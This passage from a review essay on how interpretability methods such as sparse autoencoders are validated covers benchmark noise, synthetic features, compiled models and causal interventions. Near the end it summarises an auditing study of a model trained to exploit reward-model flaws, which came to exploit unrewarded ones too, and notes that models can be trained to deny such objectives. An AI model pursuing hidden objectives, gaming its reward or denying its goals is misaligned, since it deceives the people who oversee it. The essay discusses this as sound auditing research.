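Here each z is a short list of numbers, one for each latent in the block, and each D holds the directions of that block. The featurizer calculates the length of every z, keeps the k longest and sets the others to zero. The numbers in a kept block can take any value, including negative ones. The length of z shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of it, such as a curve's orientation.

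A simplified case shows why an ordinary SAE would split a circle into pieces. Suppose the network represents a curve with orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). Each dictionary in the table reconstructs every orientation exactly.

| Dictionary | Activations for a curve at 45° | Their sum | Average sum over all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents, 90° apart | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
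| Ten latents, 36° apart | 0.77 and 0.27 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the latents' activations, so it favors ten narrow latents over four broad ones, and would favor twenty over ten. The number of curve latents therefore depends on the dictionary's capacity and doesn't measure how many curve features the network has. A block with two directions represents the whole circle with the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is always 1.

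Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data built from 128 components, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and doughnuts. Each data point was the sum of four components. For every component, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the component was present, then calculated R², the share of the variance in the component's contribution that this block reconstructed.

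Three versions of the featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on average, close to the best possible score of 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53. Two recent methods that also use multidimensional units scored 0.71 and 0.38 as published, but 0.85 and 0.88 after Fel and colleagues changed how the methods select or combine those units. Design details can decide whether a method passes this kind of test.

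The test has two limits. First, the researchers generated the data from the same assumptions they used to design the method, so the test shows that block-sparse featurizers can find manifolds in data made of manifolds, but not that real activations are made that way. Second, they scored the SAE using only as many latents as a component has dimensions, such as two for a circle. An SAE that used ten latents for a circle would score badly even if the ten together represented it perfectly. Goodfire, the company behind the method, makes a similar point in a post on whether SAEs can capture neural geometry, where it says that no single latent covers a whole curved manifold but a group of latents can reconstruct it.

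### One curve manifold or many curve detectors

Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer on InceptionV1, with 16 directions per block, and fed drawn curves at every orientation into the network. A single block was active throughout, and its contribution moved along a closed loop as the curve rotated through 360°.

Fel and colleagues decomposed this loop into harmonics. The first three go around once, twice and three times as the curve makes a full turn, and they accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated 180°, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

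Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the researchers checked whether noise could have produced the higher ones. They gave the same block an artificial input made of the first harmonic and enough random noise to match the rest of the real input. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, far below the real figures. The higher harmonics in the real data must therefore come from the network, and they were even stronger in its raw activations, at 26% and 17%.

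This rules out noise, but it doesn't distinguish one manifold from many detectors. In a ring of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations, with overlapping ranges, the activation vector would move from one neuron's axis toward the next as a curve turns, and end where it began. That path would also be a closed loop, with higher harmonics because each neuron's range is narrow. Cammarata and colleagues' description and the new one can therefore both be true of the same activations.

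Whether blocks or single directions describe activations better depends on the purpose. Fel and colleagues show that blocks can describe activations in fewer bits than single directions can. In DINOv3, a newer image model, one version of their method did best with two to four directions per block. This is a good reason to use blocks as a summary, but it doesn't show that later layers of InceptionV1 process curve orientation as one unit. Testing that would require an intervention, such as moving the activation along the loop and checking whether later layers respond as they would to a rotated curve. Fel and colleagues intervened on an image generator but not on InceptionV1.

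### What the agreement of 2024 had established

Gorton's match between latents and neurons supported several claims, and the revision affects them differently. The claim that mixed3b represents the orientation of curves still looks secure. Hand-labelled photographs and hand-built neurons, neither of which involved an SAE, also support it. The claim that the network responds to curves in the gaps between the neurons has become stronger, since the block was active at every orientation.

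The claim that each orientation has its own feature is now in doubt. The neurons and the latents agreed on it, but each neuron and each latent corresponds to only one direction. Neither could have captured a circle as a single unit, so their agreement was no evidence that the circle has separate parts. As with Othello-GPT, the later work kept the finding that the property is represented but changed the account of its form.

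The match therefore showed less about SAEs than it seemed to. It showed that an SAE can find directions that respond to particular curve orientations, including some that no neuron covers. It didn't show that an SAE finds the network's own units, and the "missing" detectors were only shown to be missing from a list of neurons.

All three studies also relied on similar drawings of curves. If the neurons, the latents and the block all respond to something in these drawings other than the curve, such as the sharp change in brightness at the edge of the line, comparing them on the drawings won't reveal it. The photographs provide some protection against this, but the researchers used them less systematically.

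The revision creates a problem for anyone who still uses the neurons as a standard. Suppose curves are equally common at every orientation, and a known neuron is active on a tenth of them. A block that is active on every curve has perfect recall for this neuron but a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. It would fail the check because it responds to curves at every orientation, while the neuron responds to only some. A classifier that also used the position within the block could recover the neuron's range of orientations and pass.

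Fel and colleagues introduce the curve detectors as "a known ground truth" and then revise the account of them. This is consistent only if they take as known that the layer represents curve orientation and treat the number of features as open. The curve experiment then validates the method on orientation, but not on the number of features, where the new answer differs from the old one.

It is also unclear which older method this comparison uses. Fel and colleagues plot latents that they call TopK and credit to Gorton, but Gorton's paper describes SAEs with the original sparsity penalty. They may have trained their own SAE or used the wrong label. This probably matters little for the general point about narrow latents, but it would matter to anyone trying to work out which SAE passed or failed.

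The new standard may not last either. Fel and colleagues call their model of activations a hypothesis, and they suspect that blocks would be a poor fit for language and video.

### Noisy comparisons between new variants

Designs for language-model SAEs change faster than this, usually in small steps. Chanin describes a cycle in which someone changes the sparsity penalty or the activation rule and reports a better score on a standard test, and others then build on that design. This produces progress only if the tests rank SAEs correctly, and the audit of SAEBench examined whether they do.

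If rerunning a test on one SAE gives scores with standard deviation s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the multiplier at the 95% level is 2.78. Two scores therefore have to differ by about 3.9 × s before the difference is reliable. The table gives results for one public SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
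|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Success at changing a fact, part of the RAVEL editing test | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

The last two tests have worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender always go together. The test then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much better the probe gets at identifying professions. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that most affect the probe for one profession and checks whether the probes for other professions still work.

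These are the two metrics whose scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. The score for spurious correlation removal also fell on two of four SAEs at the usual setting of ten latents.

Chanin also tried the tests on artificial data with known features, where a perfect SAE could be built from the true directions and activations. On the spurious correlation removal test, again at its usual setting, this perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

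The better tests can still miss errors in an SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE so that every latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. The probing and description scores did not change, because these tests use only the activations. Evaluating a change to the decoder therefore requires a different test, such as editing, on which the shuffled SAE's score collapsed.

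The experiment most relevant to small design changes compared four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they had. Chanin trained each kind with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the four kinds by more than chance, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The other three were two versions of the larger probing test and one part of the editing test. On several of the other 27 metrics, a different kind scored best with each seed.

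Chanin then tested whether the metrics ranked SAEs similarly, leaving out metrics with more noise than signal. The average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 on a set of four very different SAEs. On the four similar ones it was 0.08, so one metric's ranking would be almost no help in predicting another's.

The correlation could have fallen even if the metrics measure the same thing. Suppose each metric is true quality plus its own noise with a variance of 1. If true quality varies across the SAEs with a variance of 4, two metrics correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If the SAEs are more alike and the variance is only 0.25, they correlate at 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The Matryoshka SAEs may have been about equally good. Four SAEs are also very few for comparing rankings, and all came from one language model.

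Either way, a researcher choosing between similar SAEs can't rely on most of these scores. If four variants are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, the best score will on average be about one standard deviation above the true value. A paper that reports only the best score will seem to show an improvement, and the next paper will build on it.

A tie on noisy metrics doesn't show that old evidence carries over to a new variant, because the two variants can still differ in the respect that matters for a task. Makelov and colleagues' SAEs failed at editing the indirect object identification circuit, but succeeded after a modest change of activation rule and a better search.

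### How errors build up along a chain

If researchers validate each new method against the last one, small disagreements can accumulate. Take a reference result that correctly labels a set of texts as positive or negative. The first new method agrees with it on 95% of the texts. The second agrees with the first on 95%, the third with the second on 95%, and so on. Assume also that each method disagrees with its predecessor on a random selection of texts, unrelated to earlier disagreements. After n steps, the expected agreement with the original labels is

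(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / 2

This formula allows for cases in which a later mistake happens to cancel an earlier one.

| Steps in the chain | Agreement with the previous method | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 67.4% |

Every paper in the chain reports 95% agreement with the previous step, yet the tenth method is wrong on a third of the texts. If the disagreements never fell on the same text twice, the tenth method's accuracy would be 50%. If each method instead corrected its predecessor's mistakes, accuracy could stay high. The agreement figures are 95% in every case, but comparing the tenth method directly with the original labels can show which one occurred.

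The chain also penalizes improvement. A perfect method invented after the fifth step would agree with the fifth method on only 79.5% of the texts, well below the usual 95%, so it would look like a failure.

Directions can drift even faster. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and so do (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Both pairs pass the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for matching latents, but the first and last directions are perpendicular. A latent can therefore match one in the next version of an SAE, which can match another in the version after that, even though the first and third latents have a cosine similarity of zero.

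The curve detector studies avoided the worst of this problem. Fel and colleagues compared their block with the neurons from 2020 as well as with SAE latents, and Gorton had earlier made a comparison with the neurons too. Both could do this because the network and the procedure for drawing curves were still available. Comparisons of SAE variants on SAEBench also use fixed labels, so the larger danger there is choosing a variant that scored best because of noise.

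### Circular validation or gradual correction

Harry Collins's argument about gravitational waves in *Changing Order* (1985) is the pessimistic account of this situation. Researchers judge an instrument by whether it gives the right results, but they need a good instrument to know which results are right. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It doesn't arise where people can recognize success independently, as with a laser, which visibly works or doesn't.

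The curve manifold could easily become an example of circular validation. One reason to trust the block-sparse featurizer is that it recovers the whole manifold, but that recovery is also the main evidence that a single manifold exists. Defenders of SAEs could reply that the featurizer merges features that are really separate. Comparing more methods won't settle this, because each side can judge a method by whether it supports their view.

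Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) gives a more hopeful account. Early thermometer makers faced a similar circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, which is unreliable but right often enough to be useful. Simple instruments without a numerical scale mostly agreed with sensation, and people came to trust them where sensation contradicted itself, as when the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold.

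These instruments helped investigators find fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, from which they built numerical scales. Better thermometers then showed that the boiling point was less fixed than people had thought, and investigators learned to control the conditions. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another, without assuming that any of them was correct. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers remained consistent when he varied their construction. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

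A chain of validations can therefore reduce error as well as accumulate it. In thermometry, investigators could overrule the old standard when they had reason to, and they could test a new instrument in ways other than checking whether it agreed with the old one.

Interpretability meets some of these conditions. It has rough starting standards, since people can recognize a curve or a positive review without any theory of neural networks. Researchers have corrected those standards, as they did with the labels for Othello-GPT and the role of word order in indirect object identification. The field's fixed points are in one way better than boiling water, because anyone can download the same weights for GPT-2 small and run the same experiment. These fixed points still need checking, as Gorton's trouble with the converted network shows.

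Regnault's test would favor units that reappear from run to run. SAEs do badly on it because two SAEs that differ only in their seed often share fewer than half their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lie in roughly the same region, which suggests that groups of latents might pass the test even if single latents don't. Block-sparse featurizers look promising for this reason, but Fel and colleagues examined only one block in their curve experiment, so it doesn't show whether other seeds would give the same block.

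Lord Kelvin also gave thermometry a definition of temperature, based on the theory of heat engines, that doesn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Interpretability has no comparable definition of a feature that all researchers accept and that doesn't depend on the method used to find the feature. Defining features by their causal effect on the model's output comes closest. This works fairly well for claims about what a direction does, but less well for claims about how many features there are, since one manifold and ten detectors can have the same total effect.

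So Chang's account seems to fit questions about what a network represents and uses, because researchers can test the answers against behavior. Collins's regress remains a serious worry for questions about the correct units of analysis. Scientists also spent centuries learning to measure one quantity, temperature, while interpretability researchers move to a new model every year or two, often before they have finished correcting their account of the previous one.

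### What to recheck after a change

Researchers can't repeat every old experiment after every change, but they can work out which results the change puts at risk.

| What changed | What it puts at risk | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rule, sparsity or dictionary size | Which latents match which reference results | The original reference results, repeatability and the score of a random baseline |
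| Model, including further training or conversion to other software | The reference results themselves | Whether both copies give the same outputs, and if not, the reference results by their original method |
| Training data of the SAE | Latents for properties that have become rarer | Matches for those properties, on the data where the SAE will be used |
| Test data or labels | The measured agreement | Both methods on the new data |
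| Metric or its settings | Comparisons with published scores | The old and new methods, scored together several times |

The second row matters most for validation, because a new method's results may be correct even if they differ from earlier results on a different model. How closely two methods agree can also depend on the model, even when neither method has changed, as it did for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

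Some changes need only a partial recheck. When researchers convert a BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE after training, they keep its encoder and decoder weights, so comparisons between directions carry over exactly. Only results that depend on which latents are active need repeating. Retraining with a new seed changes both the weights and which latents are active, even if the design is the same, so researchers must search again for every match to an individual latent.

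With a small, permanent set of reference results on old models, most of this would take little effort. The set could include the curve detectors, the indirect object identification circuit and a few sentiment probes, each with a note of which parts later work has revised. Without such notes, a method would score lower for correctly finding a curve manifold or a latent for "name before 'and'".

Whoever maintains such a set would have to withhold some results from method designers and replace them from time to time. The set would also not show whether a method works on a new, much larger model, because there would be no reference results for that model at first.

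## Tests that do not depend on earlier results

Researchers can also test a method without relying on earlier findings about a model. They can create data or models for which they know the right answer, or intervene on a real model and check whether its behavior changes as predicted. These tests avoid the risk that an earlier finding is wrong, but they depend on other assumptions.

### Artificial activations with known features

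In addition to their frozen-SAE baselines, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and summed about 20 of them at varying strengths to make each activation. Every SAE had settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would reach only about 0.4.

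| How common the features were | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Variance explained by those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.9% | Almost none | About 67% |
| Some far more common than others | 43% | 7% to 9% | About 71% |

An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. The SAE has 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, so some combination of 20 probably comes close to almost any activation. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer such combinations.

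The second row is more realistic. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common ones. If the recovered features are the most common ones, 7% to 9% of the features account for 50% to 59% of all the times a feature was active, and the 43% that TopK recovered account for nearly 99%. But a researcher looking for a rare and dangerous behavior needs the rare features, which the SAEs mostly missed.

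Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include more of the structure that real features probably have. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and produces each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some of the numbers correlated. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which determines how common the feature is.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is inactive, since "golden retriever" shouldn't be active without "dog". If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
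3. Give each active feature a strength, which for a child also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for real models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each SAE latent with its best-matching feature. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. SAEs can therefore do worse than probes even when every feature is a direction, so their worse results on real models are not evidence that real features take some other form.

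Again, good reconstruction did not mean that an SAE had recovered the features well. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features badly. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

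Both experiments can be criticized for assuming that features are sparse directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this is the best case for an SAE, so a design that fails here has little hope on a real model. This defends the negative results well, but it also means that a high score is only weak evidence about real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs rather than in the assumption about features. The experiment does show that SAEs have a problem of their own, but the assumption that features are directions could also be wrong for real models.

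The other settings of the artificial data also affect which SAE design does best. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best on SynthSAEBench, but in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment they recovered about as few features as BatchTopK and JumpReLU. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let the strength of each feature vary more, the original ReLU design matched the true directions best. Nobody knows which settings are closest to those of a language model, so it is unclear which of these results should guide the choice of a design.

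### Models with known mechanisms

Artificial activations can't test a method for finding circuits, because no model computes anything with them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", which for "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns the step that checks whether a token is "x" into an MLP block and the step that averages over the tokens so far into an attention head. It also gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. A researcher can then check whether a method finds this head and MLP block.

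Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and features that never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. For the program above, they reduced it from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. When they compressed a model that sorts numbers, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to have switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position. The compressed model was more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating an interpretability method's success on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

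Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train an ordinary transformer to implement a known circuit. During training, they run the circuit on one input but replace one variable's value with its value from another input. They do the same with the transformer component assigned to that variable, and train the transformer to match the circuit's output.

Components outside the circuit could still perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also copy in activations for those components and penalize any change in the output. The collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit.

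Earlier researchers scored ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components, against circuits that people had found by hand, and the two methods did about equally well. On 16 InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, while ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly.

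Gupta and colleagues show that these models' weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained transformer, and that when ACDC removes components, these models respond more like a normally trained transformer than compiled models do. However, these models' gradients are unusually small, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every intervention test. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, in which case the ranking might not hold for normally trained models. The models are also tiny and perform one task each, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test SAEs.

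### Interventions on real models

For a real model, researchers can test an explanation by the changes in behavior it predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this into a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One half tests methods for finding circuits. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything replaced)) / (m(model) − m(everything replaced))

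A circuit with f = 1 reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. Mueller and colleagues measured how far f was from 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so that a method couldn't score well by choosing a convenient size. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average distance was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.03 for circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

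Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit for the same task, and the results show why faithfulness alone is not enough. Patching every connection exactly, instead of estimating the effects with gradients, did well on faithfulness in GPT-2, with a distance of only 0.02. But on the known circuit, its AUC for telling true connections from false ones was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the gradient methods scored 0.71 to 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

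Later methods have improved on these results, though unevenly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample, which lowered the distance on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, that team did worse than the best of the original methods, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

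The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a single variable in the activations. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one from 7 + 5. The sum 30 + 47 involves no carry. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activation from 30 + 47 to 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

RAVEL, the editing test with cities and countries, works the same way, and the benchmark includes a version of it. A method that changes nothing would again score about 50%, because half of the tests require the answer to stay the same. The table shows the success rates for Gemma-2-2B in percent, averaged over layers.

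| What the researchers replaced | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the task | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 |

The first row is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions to make these same interventions succeed. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for methods that learn without labels. It is fairer to compare SAE latents with plain entries of the activation vector, because the researchers selected both with a mask trained on the same examples. The latents did no better than the plain entries, although SAEs are meant to improve on them. But these were public SAEs, and Makelov and colleagues' SAEs did much better at editing after training on text from the task itself.

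This test still depends on a guess about which variables the model uses. For addition, no method convincingly found the carry variable, and on Gemma all methods performed at chance. The methods may have failed, or the models may add numbers without carrying. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues looked for variables only in attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, so an error in the published circuit could affect this test too.

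In the competition, a team that used nonlinear maps was much more successful at finding the variables. However, such maps, like powerful probes, might construct a variable that the model itself doesn't represent.

### When an intervention uses an unusual path

Even a successful intervention may work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda made this objection in 2023 and called the result an interpretability illusion. In an invented example, the first entry of an activation is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

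A researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71), copying the component from a negative review to a positive one. This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because the patch changes the second entry, which is the same for every review. No review affects the output this way, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that this direction carries sentiment to the output. Replacing the whole activation would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

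The risk that an intervention works through an unusual path is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. Testing on new examples doesn't remove this risk, because the same path would work on those too.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that reasonable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

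A second invented case shows how a reasonable explanation could qualify as an illusion. Suppose the first entry of an activation is x, the second is −x, and the output is their sum. The explanation "the first entry passes x to the output" is true, although the second entry always cancels it. Patching only the first entry changes the output, while replacing the whole activation doesn't. This is the previous case with the axes rotated, so whether it is an illusion depends on whether one regards the individual entries as meaningful.

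Wu and colleagues therefore seem right that the pattern doesn't make an explanation false. But in both cases sentiment at this point in the model never changes the output in normal use, and a researcher who reported only the successful patch would suggest that it does. Patching the whole activation as well is an easy way to notice this.

### Models with a planted property

Researchers can also train a property into a model and ask investigators to find it. Lindner and colleagues note that others had already done this with image classifiers by making the background correlate with the label.

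The best-known experiment on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on texts describing supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke the behavior. The fourth team did not find it, but had no access to the model's weights or training data.

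This test comes closer than the others to how people hope to use SAEs, because the teams didn't know what to look for. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in particular, since the successful teams had several tools and could use one to confirm a suspicion they got from another. Giving teams the same access except for the SAE would measure the SAE's contribution.

A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the training that planted it was concentrated and the data contains many related texts. Researchers can make the task harder by hiding those texts or training the model to deny its objective. Even an easy test can help rule out methods, since a method that can't find a heavily planted objective is unlikely to find a subtler one.

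### Combining agreement with these tests

The test a researcher needs depends on the claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels: what occurs together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. If activations at a layer predict refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the intervention works on the tested prompts, but not that refusal has no other mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks.

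Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Agreement between an SAE latent and a probe is only first-level evidence, no matter how many more probes agree.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how demanding it can be to move to an intervention. The experiments added a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, where X was a wrong answer. This made three models choose X 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the expert's choice of letter still affected the computation that produced the explanation.

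In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the letter very well (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along it affected the model more than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry, in all three runs. Most papers would probably have stopped there. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the letters, and this meaningless direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The measure that matters is

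specific effect = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled one

Eftekharizadeh concluded that the experiment had not established that the explanation used the expert's choice. The experiment did not rule this out either, because a different direction or a nonlinear code could still have carried the information. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real and scrambled interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result.

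The same control would work for an SAE latent that agrees with a sentiment probe:

1. Use agreement with the probe on one set of reviews to choose the latent.
2. Shuffle the labels, train another probe on them, and choose the latent that best agrees with it. This search has the same freedom to find a match by luck.
3. On new reviews, patch along both latents' directions, checking that the changes to the activations are equally large.
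4. Patch the whole activation too, to see whether sentiment at this point normally affects the output.

Agreement with a probe is useful for choosing which latent to patch, because patching tens of thousands of latents would take far longer than comparing them with the probe. The claim that the model uses the direction then depends on how much more the output changes when the chosen latent is patched than when a latent chosen with shuffled labels is patched.

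Artificial data could also provide measured probabilities of agreement to replace the made-up ones in the earlier Bayesian example. On SynthSAEBench, a researcher could train probes for some of the known features and count how often latents agree with the probes, both when the latents track the feature and when they don't. The likelihood ratio from these counts would apply to GPT-2 only as far as the artificial data resemble GPT-2's activations, so it would be sensible to repeat the count with different amounts of overlap and correlation and report the full range of ratios.
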